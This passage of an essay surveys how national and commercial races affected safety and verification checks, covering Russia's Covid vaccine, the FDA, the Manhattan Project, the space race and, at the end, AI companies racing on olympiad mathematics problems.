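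The registration certificate postponed civilian use until 1 January 2021, although the health ministry talked of mass vaccination in October. The vaccine appears to have worked. According to *The Coming of Age of Nucleic Acid Vaccines during COVID-19*, interim results published in February 2021 put its efficacy against symptomatic disease at 91.6 percent. Russia's claim was probably correct, but skipping the check gave others good reason to doubt it. When the developers announced 92 percent efficacy in November, two days after Pfizer and BioNTech had reported more than 90 percent, many scientists were sceptical, partly because nobody outside had seen the trial's protocol. Critics also found what looked like repeated numbers in the published early data.

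The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a different deadline, the presidential election on 3 November. In September it drafted guidance asking vaccine makers to follow their volunteers for a median of at least two months after the final dose before applying for emergency authorisation. The two-month wait would almost certainly rule out a vaccine before the election. Krause and Gruber (2020), both officials in the FDA's vaccine office, explained the reasoning in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Harmful reactions to vaccines generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves time to notice and assess them, and short-lived protection might start to fade in the second month. Two months was already a compromise, since the FDA generally wants at least six months of safety data to license a vaccine, and the World Health Organization was proposing three months of efficacy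 data for its own emergency list.

White House officials objected to requiring two months of safety data and held up the guidance for weeks, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led panel of the House of Representatives. On 6 October the FDA published the requirement anyway, in an appendix to briefing papers on its website. Trump called it "just another political hit job", quoted in AFP's *US agency wants 2 months safety data before approving COVID-19 vaccine* (2020). That same day, his chief of staff phoned Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, to say the guidance was approved. The FDA authorised the first vaccine in December.

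More people may have died because of the wait, since Covid was killing thousands of Americans every week. But few doses were available in October, and many people might have refused a vaccine that seemed timed for the election.

Weeks earlier, the FDA had given way on another treatment, blood plasma from recovered patients. Officials at the National Institutes of Health thought there was too little evidence that it worked, and Trump complained about the delay. The FDA authorised plasma on 23 August, the day before the Republican convention opened. Hahn grossly overstated its benefits at a White House press conference and then apologised. The subcommittee's majority had a political interest in embarrassing Trump, and its account relies heavily on Hahn, who had his own reputation to protect, but the order of events was public at the time.

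### Why some checks held

The plasma and vaccine decisions are the closest comparison among these cases because the same agency made both, under the same president, about six weeks apart. For vaccines, the FDA had already advised manufacturers of a specific minimum. Hahn told the subcommittee that he resisted changing it because the press would report any change and the public would trust the vaccines less. For plasma, the FDA relied on the law's general test, that a product "may be effective", which officials could stretch without visibly breaking a rule. Like the vaccine minimum, the criteria for new elements were hard to adjust to suit a favourite, because the working group settled them before it judged the disputed claims.

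False claims lasted longer when few laboratories could test them, and peer review by journals does not explain the difference. Hwang's 2004 paper and the Berkeley paper on element 118 both passed review and stood for about two years. Pons and Fleischmann went to the press first, and their claim was in serious trouble within six weeks. Skipping review did not help, and it left other scientists with a good deal of guesswork. But almost any chemist could try cold fusion, while very few laboratories had a suitable accelerator or a supply of human eggs. In both of the slower cases, outsiders also had to trust data they could not inspect. Access to the raw data and samples matters much more when only a few groups can repeat an experiment.

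It also matters whom the checkers answer to, though formal lines of authority can mislead. Newton's committee and Russia's health ministry both answered to someone who wanted a particular result. So did the FDA, whose commissioner the president could dismiss, and Seoul National University was investigating its own star researcher. But outsiders were watching the FDA and the university and would notice a bad decision.

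Russia's vaccine is the only one of the five cases in which a government's wish to be first clearly changed when a check took place. In the cold fusion and Hwang cases, national hopes formed around a claim after scientists had made it, and they affected funding and criticism more than the original work. The pressure on the FDA came from an election. Fabrication can also occur without a national race, as it did when Surgisphere's data fooled two leading medical journals.

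Five famous cases also cannot show how often races damage checking. Scandals attract historians and journalists, but almost nobody writes about a race in which a referee asked for one more experiment and got it. Successful frauds are missing too, because nobody has found them. The element disputes come closest to a fair sample, because the unions' panels worked through the competing claims for a whole series of elements and published their reasons for accepting some and rejecting others.

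## The Manhattan Project: checking results in secret

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme, with British and Canadian help, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Advocates of national AI programmes often cite it as a model. Its leaders began it because they feared Germany would get the bomb first, and for most of the project nobody outside could test its claims or ask about its risks. Physicists had already imposed secrecy on themselves before the project began.

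### How physicists stopped publishing

Early in 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split, or fission, when a neutron hits it. If each fission released more than one neutron, the reaction might spread from nucleus to nucleus and release enormous energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had feared such a chain reaction since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep quiet about it. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, at first replied "Nuts!" and dismissed the idea.

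Szilard and his friends worked out a plan that preserved priority but postponed publication. Authors would send their papers to journals, which would hold them unprinted as proof of who had been first. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. British physicists agreed, and Fermi went along with the majority. But Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused. He disliked secrecy, doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and worried that he would lose credit and funding if others published first. An American press release had just credited another group with his team's discovery, which probably added to his reluctance.

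On 22 April 1939 Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5. The paper led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries started research programmes. In this case the wish for priority encouraged open publication, which helped to start an arms race.

The war made physicists more willing to keep results secret. In 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay another. Turner did not realise that his paper described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium. Szilard proposed paying young physicists to withhold their results, because they had not yet made their names. In June two Berkeley physicists published a closely related result without seeing its importance, and scientists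 as far away as Britain protested.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official 1945 account, dates Breit's proposal to a meeting in April, while Weart dates his letters to the editors to around June. Breit's committee circulated each paper among specialists by mail, released the harmless ones and held the others, promising to publish them later with their original dates. The government took no part. TIME reported that the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had so little left to print that it went from two issues a month to one.

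Breit's committee judged whether a paper would help an enemy, not whether it was right, though its process looked a lot like peer review.

### What replaced open review

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project from 1942, divided it into compartments so that people knew only what their job required. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, won an exception for his scientists, who could discuss one another's work at a weekly meeting. Committees of senior scientists and engineers also reviewed the main decisions.

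Some of the most useful checks came from people who did the same work in a different way. Physicists in Chicago designed the plutonium reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, with about 1,500 channels for uranium. Engineers at DuPont, the chemical company that built it, added about 500 more as a margin for the unexpected. The reactor started up in September 1944 but shut itself down within hours, because fission had produced a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons. The extra channels let the operators add enough uranium to overcome the absorption.

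Two days before the first bomb test, scientists at Los Alamos fired the bomb's explosive shell without its plutonium, and the result seemed to show that the weapon would fail. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, worked through the night and found that the instruments would have given the same reading for a perfect implosion.

Compartmentalizing information created hazards. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Visitors from Los Alamos found them storing the uranium in water, which slows neutrons and so lets a chain reaction start with much less uranium. Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety until the army let the workers learn why the danger existed.

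These reviewers were often excellent and sometimes disagreed sharply, but they all ultimately answered to Groves, so their checks were not independent.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In July 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a small group at Berkeley to discuss bomb theory. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present. Teller worried that a bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere burned. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Bethe estimated this was very unlikely. Oppenheimer still took a train to see Arthur Compton, head of the project's Chicago laboratory, and they concluded that they needed more experiments.

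Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier version in 1943. LA-602 compares the energy that fusion adds to very hot air with the energy the air loses.

When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can form a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), releasing up to 17.7 MeV. An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit of energy that physicists also use for temperature, with 1 MeV equal to about 11.6 billion degrees. The average gain per second for each nitrogen nucleus is

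gain = ½ × *N* × σ × *v* × *Q*

Here *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, *v* is the average relative speed of the nuclei, and *Q* is the 17.7 MeV. The factor of ½ avoids counting each collision twice. Nobody had measured σ, so Konopinski and his colleagues assumed the worst case, in which two nuclei fuse whenever they touch. This makes σ about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. At a temperature of 10 MeV, *v* is about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres a second, and each nucleus gains about 1.3 MeV every millionth of a second.

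Hot nuclei lose energy to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. LA-602 found that this loss exceeds the energy gained from fusion at every temperature. Its "safety factor", the loss divided by the gain, is very large at low temperatures but falls to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV.

A factor of 1.6 is uncomfortably small, but no bomb then planned could approach those temperatures. The alpha particles would travel about 57 metres through the air, so they would escape a smaller ball of hot air before they could heat it. Heating the nuclei in a ball of that radius to 10 MeV would take about 6 × 10³² MeV, roughly a million times the energy of the first test. LA-602 also assumed that at most 1 percent of a bomb's energy would heat the air in this way, which raises the shortfall to a factor of about a hundred million.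 A much bigger bomb would face another obstacle, because X-rays crossing a large ball of hot air would take extra energy from its electrons before escaping.

LA-602 left open a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way. It also warned that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world with radioactivity. It concluded that further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had too little experimental support.

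Experiments came later, in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that they fused less readily than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, nobody directly told the physicists who made the measurements what they were for. The physicists therefore had no reason to hope for a particular result, but they also couldn't point out if the theorists had asked for the wrong measurement.

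The scientists were much vaguer about how much risk they would accept. Compton later recalled that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, a remark quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. But he reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck in an interview that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that it came out slightly lower. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that LA-602 contains no probability and nothing from which to calculate one. When Kent asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large.

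If the real risk had been three in a million, the expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people would have been about 7,000. No elected body discussed whether that risk was acceptable. Kent argues that for experiments like this, people should settle the acceptable risk beforehand and involve experts with no stake in going ahead.

Outsiders had to wait until after the war for an answer to whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Bethe (1946) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a bomb heats the surrounding air to about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star reaches about 20 million. Even at that higher temperature, the carbon in the Sun would take several million years to burn up. He still wanted a new calculation before anyone tested an improved bomb. His article appeared eight months after the first test, so readers could check his reasoning but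 could no longer influence the decision to carry it out.

### Graphite in America and Germany

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, which made graphite, a form of pure carbon, a good candidate. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result secret and Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually took Szilard's side.

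Graphite works as a reactor moderator only if it is extremely pure. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that one part per million by weight raises the graphite's total absorption by about a quarter. Szilard pressed American manufacturers for graphite with less boron, and the Americans built their reactors with it.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured absorption in graphite from the Siemens company and got a much higher figure than the Americans had. In the usual account, they overlooked the boron in the graphite and let air into the gaps between the blocks, and Germany therefore gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart suggests that if the American figure had appeared in print, the war might conceivably have gone differently. On this view, secrecy protected the Allies by denying Germany a second measurement to compare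 with its own.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II*, dispute this account. They find that both countries used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which made the American results less accurate too. They also find that American industry could make very pure graphite from petroleum coke, while German graphite came from coal and contained more boron than any sample Fermi considered. EPJ H's summary of their work, *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, calls the German decision a rational response to the materials available.

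Others have defended Bothe's experiment and argued that a reactor could have run on his graphite. Some historians doubt that the German scientists tried very hard to build a working reactor. The physicist Wilhelm Hanle told the German army about the boron impurities later in 1941, but the army decided that purer graphite would cost too much. If cost was the obstacle, the main difference between the two countries was money and raw materials, and publishing the American figure would probably have helped Germany less than Weart thought. German officials might still have concluded from it that purer graphite was worth paying for.

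### Trinity and the people downwind

The first bomb test, called Trinity, was in the New Mexico desert at 5:29 a.m. on 16 July 1945. President Harry Truman was at Potsdam, near Berlin, where his conference with Joseph Stalin and Winston Churchill opened the next day, and he wanted to know whether he had a working bomb. Thunderstorms crossed the site in the hours before the test. Rain could have washed radioactive fallout onto nearby towns, but Groves and Oppenheimer delayed the test by only an hour and a half.

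Scientists had thought mainly about the blast until Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned in June that fallout could be dangerous. The project then sent out teams with radiation meters and put soldiers on standby to evacuate people, but it did not warn residents. After the test, the army said an ammunition store had exploded. The soldiers evacuated nobody, although the monitors measured high radiation in places and later found a family living in a canyon they had thought was empty. Many ranchers drank rainwater collected from their roofs.

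Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves five days after the test that the site was too small. He recommended that any similar test be held where no one lived within 150 miles.

Nobody systematically tracked the health of the people downwind, who became eligible for federal compensation only in 2025. In 2020 the National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout had caused several hundred cancers, mostly of the thyroid. *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (Philippe, Alzner and colleagues, 2023) combined historical weather records with a computer model to trace the dust, and found that it reached 46 states within ten days. This fits the radioactive contamination that makers of X-ray film found in 1945 in packaging from Indiana and Iowa. But weather observations from 1945 are sparse and the size of the dust particles is uncertain,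 so the broad pattern is more reliable than the amount in any one place.

### The injections and the criticality deaths

Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to learn how to estimate the plutonium in a worker's body from the amount in the urine, so that they could set safety limits. There is almost no evidence that the patients understood what they were receiving. Workers did need protection, but the doctors gave 15 of the 18 injections after Japan had surrendered, when wartime urgency was no longer an excuse. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the project, ordered staff to withhold documents on human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The patients' names became public only in the 1990s.

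The project also harmed its own scientists. On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, the physicist Harry Daghlian was working alone at night at Los Alamos, stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium to see how close it would come to a chain reaction. He dropped a brick onto the plutonium, and the burst of radiation killed him within a month. The following May, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same plutonium, using a screwdriver to hold two half-shells of beryllium apart. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos then banned doing such experiments by hand and moved the operators to a control room a safe distance away.

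Daghlian and Slotin were experts who understood the danger, and no enemy was close to beating them. Slotin's laboratory had a deadline, the bomb tests in the Pacific that summer, but the method was already routine. The laboratory had got used to a dangerous wartime practice, and nobody with the authority to stop it did so until the second death.

### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army published an account of the whole project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Groves had commissioned it before the bomb was ready. It gave citizens enough information to debate what to do about atomic energy. The project's scientists could discuss in public little about the project beyond what it contained.

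The Smyth Report explained the physics and the main ways of making bomb material but left out how the plutonium bomb worked and much of the chemistry and engineering. Readers could follow the reasoning but couldn't repeat the results, so the report opened the project to public debate much more than to scientific checking. The government alone decided what to include.

The old priority system partly returned. In 1946 the *Physical Review* printed Turner's paper with its 1940 date of receipt, much as Breit had promised. But that year Congress also passed a law that kept information about making nuclear weapons secret unless officials decided to release it. The loss of openness in this field outlasted the emergency that caused it, so it counts as erosion.

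### Race, war or secrecy

The project checked hardest where failure would be obvious. If the plutonium bomb had fizzled in the desert, everyone in charge would have known within a second. Fallout caused illnesses that appeared years later, and no one could tell which cancers were due to it. The scientists also took seriously the danger of igniting the atmosphere, which would have killed them and their families along with outsiders. That danger resembles the disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which harms the winner along with everyone else, whereas fallout mostly harmed people who had no say. The deaths of Daghlian and Slotin don't fit this pattern, since their experiments endangered the experimenters themselves.

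The timing suggests that racing explains only part of the neglect. Fear of a German bomb started the project, and probably did more than anything else to make secrecy acceptable. But by late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that his laboratory never worked harder to speed things up than in the months after the surrender. The deadline for Trinity came from the war with Japan and the Potsdam conference, and most of the plutonium injections came later. Secrecy lasted throughout and kept residents, patients and Congress from objecting.

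Secrecy can't be the whole explanation either. In the 1950s the United States was in an open race with the Soviet Union, and the public knew about the American tests in Nevada. Between 40 and 95 stations across the country collected fallout from October 1951 to November 1958. Even so, the government exploded 93 more bombs at the Nevada site in the open air by 1962. The Atomic Energy Commission both ran the tests and told the public they were safe.

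## The space race: safety checks on a political schedule

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, it competed with the United States for further firsts in space. Each government treated its own firsts as proof that its political system worked better. In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy gave NASA, the American space agency, the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, so its engineers worked to a political deadline. Secrecy had kept the Manhattan Project's hazards from outsiders, but NASA worked largely in public. Soviet officials usually announced a crewed flight only once it was in orbit and hid most of their failures.

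### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in an Apollo capsule on its launch pad in Florida. The rocket held no fuel. A fire broke out in the cabin and killed all three, mainly through poisonous gases.

NASA appointed a review board mostly from its own staff, but the board still described the test conditions as "extremely hazardous" in NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*. The cabin contained pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the pressure of the air outside. In space it would have held pure oxygen at only 5 pounds per square inch, so the fire on the pad had more than three times as much oxygen.

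The board never identified the ignition source for certain, but thought it was most likely an electrical arc near the floor, where power wiring ran past the equipment that supplied the cabin's oxygen. It found faults in the design, manufacture and inspection of the wiring, and too much flammable material nearby. Pressure from the fire held the inner hatch shut until the cabin burst, and the crew lost consciousness soon afterwards.

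The test had mistakenly been classed as non-hazardous. *Moonport*, a NASA history of the launch site, explains that the space centre therefore did not take its usual precautions for dangerous tests. As a result, no firefighters or doctors were standing by, and nobody had written a procedure for getting a crew out of a burning capsule.

The board also found signs of haste. Test staff received 209 pages of revised procedures at 5:30 the evening before the test and four more pages that morning. North American Aviation, which built the capsule, had delivered it with 113 significant engineering orders not yet carried out. Managers agreed orally to start the test without completing and signing the list of problems that had to be settled first. But the board concluded that the late revisions did not contribute to the accident, so they are stronger evidence that checking had become lax than that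 lax checking caused the fire.

A Senate committee offered a different explanation in NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968). It concluded that NASA had become complacent after using pure oxygen for years without a fire. Officials believed they had removed everything that could start a fire, despite ample published evidence of the danger. After the accident, engineers set fire to a full-size mock-up of the cabin, which burned much as the real one had. They could have run this test before the accident, and it would have taken far less time than the 21 months between the accident and the first crewed Apollo flight.

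There had been a warning of sorts in late 1965, when Major General Samuel Phillips, the Apollo programme director, led a review of North American to find out why its work was late and over budget. NASA's *Phillips Report* (1965) describes poor workmanship, defects that the company's inspectors missed but NASA's caught, and engineers who ignored the agreed system for controlling design changes. The company was shipping hardware with thousands of hours of work left to do.

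Phillips did not mention fire, and he was at least as worried about delay as about quality. His superior, George Mueller, had already cut seven test and flight capsules from the programme to save time and money. NASA was therefore demanding faster and better work from a company that was failing at both. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the review had little direct bearing on the fire but proved that NASA had broken its legal duty to keep Congress fully informed. Even James Webb, the head of NASA, apparently did not know about the review until after the fire.

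The fire made NASA much stricter. On 1 February 1967 a senior manager in Houston, George Low, restricted tests that used concentrated oxygen. Only the centre's director could make an exception for an urgent schedule, according to the order reproduced by Apollo Explorer. NASA (1968) lists the later changes:

- Every test in pure oxygen now counted as hazardous, and launch pads needed firefighting and rescue equipment.
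- Engineers strictly limited the flammable material in the cabin and designed a hatch that opened quickly.
- A new flight safety office reviewed designs and tests without answering to the managers who ran the flights.

The safety office was still part of NASA, so it was not fully independent. NASA made these changes in the middle of the race and kept Kennedy's deadline.

The Soviet Union had already lost a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, in a similar fire. Inside Science notes that he died of burns in 1961, three weeks before the first human spaceflight, after a fire in a chamber with extra oxygen. Soviet officials hid his death until the 1980s. If they had made it public, NASA might have looked again at its own tests, although it had paid little attention to the evidence it already had.

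### Soyuz 1

In March 1967 Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of cosmonaut training, told Warsaw Radio that the Apollo astronauts had died because of unnecessary haste and that the Soviet programme was in no such hurry. Six weeks later the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov took off in Soyuz 1, the first crewed flight of a new spacecraft. A second ship was to launch the next day and dock with it, and two cosmonauts would then cross from one ship to the other.

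The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, which draws on archive recordings and participants' diaries, describes the three uncrewed tests that came before. The first ship was destroyed after it failed to point the right way for its return. The second launch ended in an explosion that wrecked the pad. The third ship came back with a hole in its heat shield and sank in a lake.

No Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, while NASA had flown ten crewed missions in its Gemini programme. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and Dmitry Ustinov, who oversaw the space programme for the Communist Party, wanted a success around May Day in 1967, the year of the revolution's fiftieth anniversary. But most of the engineers the design bureau consulted also recommended a crew for the next flight. Vasily Mishin, the chief designer, later complained of officials shouting "Let's go, let's go!", but denied that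 the deadlines had caused his staff to make errors.

At a meeting on 14 April, nine days before the launch, technical managers reported at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft, according to The Space Review. At least three senior people objected to the flight at different stages, and majority votes overruled them. Once Komarov was in orbit, one of his two solar panels failed to open and a sensor he needed for steering stopped working. Mission control cancelled the second launch and told him to come home. His main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve tangled with a smaller parachute still attached, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour.

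The official inquiry concluded that air pressure in the cabin had squeezed the parachute container and jammed the parachute. The test flights could not have revealed this, because only the third ship had come down intact enough to use its parachutes, and the hole in its heat shield had let the cabin pressure escape. Another uncrewed flight with a sealed cabin might have exposed the fault, though at least four drop tests had gone well. None of the objectors had suspected the parachutes.

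Engineers also circulated an unofficial explanation that factory workers had heated the capsules without the parachute containers in place, which left the inside walls rough and sticky. Some workers denied this. The Space Review notes that under either explanation the second ship had the same fault, so if the first flight had gone more smoothly, four men would probably have died instead of one.

Some of the best-known details of this story are poorly supported. Komarov supposedly screamed in rage at the country's leaders as he fell, but no credible source has produced a recording, and Air & Space's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* explains that the antenna he would have needed was in the lines of the parachute that never came out. Another story is that he expected to die but flew to save his friend Yuri Gagarin, the backup pilot. Its main source is Venyamin Russayev, a former KGB officer whom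 the book *Starman* quotes at length. Russayev's interviews are also the source of the often-repeated figure of 203 known defects. Gizmodo's *What really happened to cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov* reported that the book's writers may never have met Russayev. Mishin's notes suggest Komarov himself was pressing for a crewed flight.

In the documented account, managers broke their own rule that a spacecraft should complete a successful automated flight before carrying a crew, in large part because of political deadlines. They had already bent the rule for the first spacewalk in 1965, when the ship had not had a fully successful test flight either.

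### A rocket that nobody tested whole

The N1 was the Soviet counterpart of the American Saturn V Moon rocket. Its first stage had 30 engines, and engineers never fired them all together on the ground. Amusing Planet's *N1* (2025) reports that no test stand at the launch site could hold the stage, and that schedule pressure discouraged anyone from building one. Each engine could run only once, so engineers tested samples from each batch and flew others that had never been lit.

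On the N1's first launch, in February 1969, all 30 engines shut down after about 70 seconds, as Popular Science's *This Rocket Failed to Put Soviets on the Moon* recounts. In July a second N1 fell back and destroyed its pad, less than three weeks before Americans landed on the Moon. Two more launches failed. The Saturn V's designers had saved time too, by flying all three stages together on the first launch instead of adding them one flight at a time, but they had first fired each complete stage on a stand.

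The Soviet programme was chronically short of money, which explains part of the difference. The government also approved a Moon landing only in 1964, three years after Kennedy proposed an American one. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a team that knows it is weak will drop precautions to catch up. The Apollo 1 fire does not fit it, because the Americans were ahead by 1967.

### How Gagarin landed

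On 12 April 1961 Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, orbiting the Earth once in the Vostok 1 capsule. As planned, he ejected about 7 kilometres above the ground and landed with his own parachute. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), which certifies aviation records, expected pilots to land with their craft.

In May the Soviet Union sent the FAI a file to support three record claims, including one for flight duration. History News Network's *Gagarin's Falsified Record* reports that the file included a Soviet sports official's signed statement that Gagarin "landed with the 'Vostok' spaceship". FAI's *History of Manned Spaceflight* adds that the claimed launch site was about 320 kilometres from the real one. The officials lied about the site to protect a missile base and about the landing to protect the record.

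The concealment was incomplete. Attivissimo, an Italian journalist, found newspapers from 1961 that reported the parachute. Soviet sources did not clearly admit it until 1971, when Gagarin's record was long established. The FAI's anniversary article *Let's go!* (2021) explains that the federation changed its rules to suit spaceflight and so could ratify the records, but it does not mention the false statement.

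Gagarin was the first person to orbit the Earth, and the way he landed did not change that. The FAI's check failed because it relied on documents supplied by the country making the claim. National pressure corrupted the evidence the FAI received, though the check itself remained in place.

### What a rival could see

Each side was also tracking the other's flights, which made its rival harder to mislead. In *Red Star in Orbit*, the space writer James Oberg describes a rumour that another cosmonaut had flown shortly before Gagarin. Radar stations in the United States and Europe showed that there had been no such launch. Soviet stations could pick up radio signals from Apollo, and the Soviet government, which had strong reason to expose a fake, never disputed the Moon landings. NASA also gave samples of Moon rock to laboratories in other countries.

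Rivals were better at confirming that a flight had happened than at finding out how safe it was. During Soyuz 1 the Soviet news agency reported that the mission was going well. A declassified CIA note shows that American analysts had detected no manoeuvres, worked out that two of the ship's three seats were empty, and guessed that technical problems had prevented a second launch. But they counted only two earlier uncrewed tests, apparently missing the one that exploded on the pad.

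Intelligence findings did not reach the public either. American spy satellites photographed the N1's launch site from 1963, according to Day and Siddiqi's *The Moon in the crosshairs*. Soviet citizens did not learn until 1989 that their country had spent 4.5 billion rubles trying to land a man on the Moon (Siddiqi, *Fighting Each Other*, 2014).

### Apollo 8

After the fire, Low took over the Apollo spacecraft programme and set up a board that had to approve every change to the design. With this system, called configuration control, managers always knew exactly what was in each spacecraft, which they had not known about Apollo 1. Low later recalled that between June 1967 and July 1969 the board considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341. Before each flight, managers and contractors also met for a readiness review, where they had to vouch for their own part of the mission.

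In August 1968 Low proposed using the next Saturn V to send a crew around the Moon that December. The lunar module, the landing craft, was late, and waiting for it could have made NASA miss its 1969 deadline. American intelligence analysts also thought a Soviet crew might soon fly around the Moon. No one had yet flown on a Saturn V. On its last test, in April, the rocket had shaken violently, two engines had stopped early and another had failed to restart.

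Engineers traced the engine failures to a thin fuel line that vibrated until it broke in the vacuum of space. Test conditions had again hidden a defect, because in ground tests air froze onto the line and damped its vibrations. This time the engineers reproduced the failure in a vacuum, redesigned the line and tested the new version before anyone flew.

NASA made the Moon flight conditional on the success of Apollo 7, a crewed test in Earth orbit that October, and announced its decision only after that mission succeeded. Apollo 8's crew would first check the ship in Earth orbit, then follow a path that would swing them around the Moon and home if their engine failed on the way. They would enter lunar orbit only if everything was still working. Low had responded to the delay by flying the parts that were ready, unlike the managers of Soyuz 1, who launched a ship before it was ready.

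Apollo 8 succeeded, but it was also lucky. It flew without a lunar module, so the crew had only one engine to get them out of lunar orbit and no spare craft. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, the crew survived by sheltering in their lunar module. The same explosion on Apollo 8 would have killed its crew, whatever the readiness reviews had concluded.

Soviet managers had become more cautious as well. In late 1968 they were testing a craft that could have carried cosmonauts around the Moon, but it kept failing on uncrewed flights, and they let Apollo 8 go first.

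### Challenger and Columbia

Lax checking at NASA continued after it had won the space race, which suggests that national rivalry was not the main cause. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch and killed its crew of seven. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against the launch the night before, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected.

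The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers, devoted a chapter of its report to schedule pressure. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. The Soviet shuttle had not yet flown, and no other country was about to beat NASA to anything that depended on this launch. The shuttle competed with Europe's Ariane rocket for commercial satellites, but NASA had chosen its flight rate largely to justify the shuttle's cost.

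George Mueller had made a similar argument about Apollo. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history, he believed that going slower would cost more because NASA would have to pay its workforce for longer. Some of the hurry attributed to the Moon race may therefore have been an effort to limit payroll costs.

The Rogers Commission also found that the extensive safety programme of the Apollo years had become ineffective by 1986. Most of this decline happened after the race was over. Falling budgets and a run of successful flights seem to have been enough to cause it, so checks can weaken without a national race. The race may still be to blame for Soyuz 1, where the political deadlines are well documented.

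On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. Foam from its fuel tank had punched a hole in the left wing during launch. Russia was by then NASA's partner in building the International Space Station, but NASA had promised to complete the station's American core by 19 February 2004, and some managers had a screensaver that counted down to the date. Foam had broken off in a similar way four months earlier, and managers had let the next flights go ahead without solving the problem. While Columbia was in orbit, they turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the wing.

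The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia found that NASA's safety staff depended for their funding on the programmes they were supposed to oversee. It recommended an independent technical authority with its own budget, some 35 years after NASA set up its independent flight safety office in response to the Apollo fire.

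## Races between AI companies to solve open mathematical problems

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies raced to solve hard mathematical problems, partly because solving a famous one is an easy way to show the public what a model can do. Haste in mathematics mostly damages credit, understanding and trust, because announcing a proof too early does not put lives at risk.

### Two hasty announcements in 2025

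The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for high-school students. In 2025 its organisers worked with several AI companies that wanted to test their models on the students' problems. GDN Online reported that the judges certified these companies' results and asked them to publish on 28 July. OpenAI, which had not entered, tried the problems independently, had three outside medallists grade the answers, and announced a gold-medal score on 19 July.

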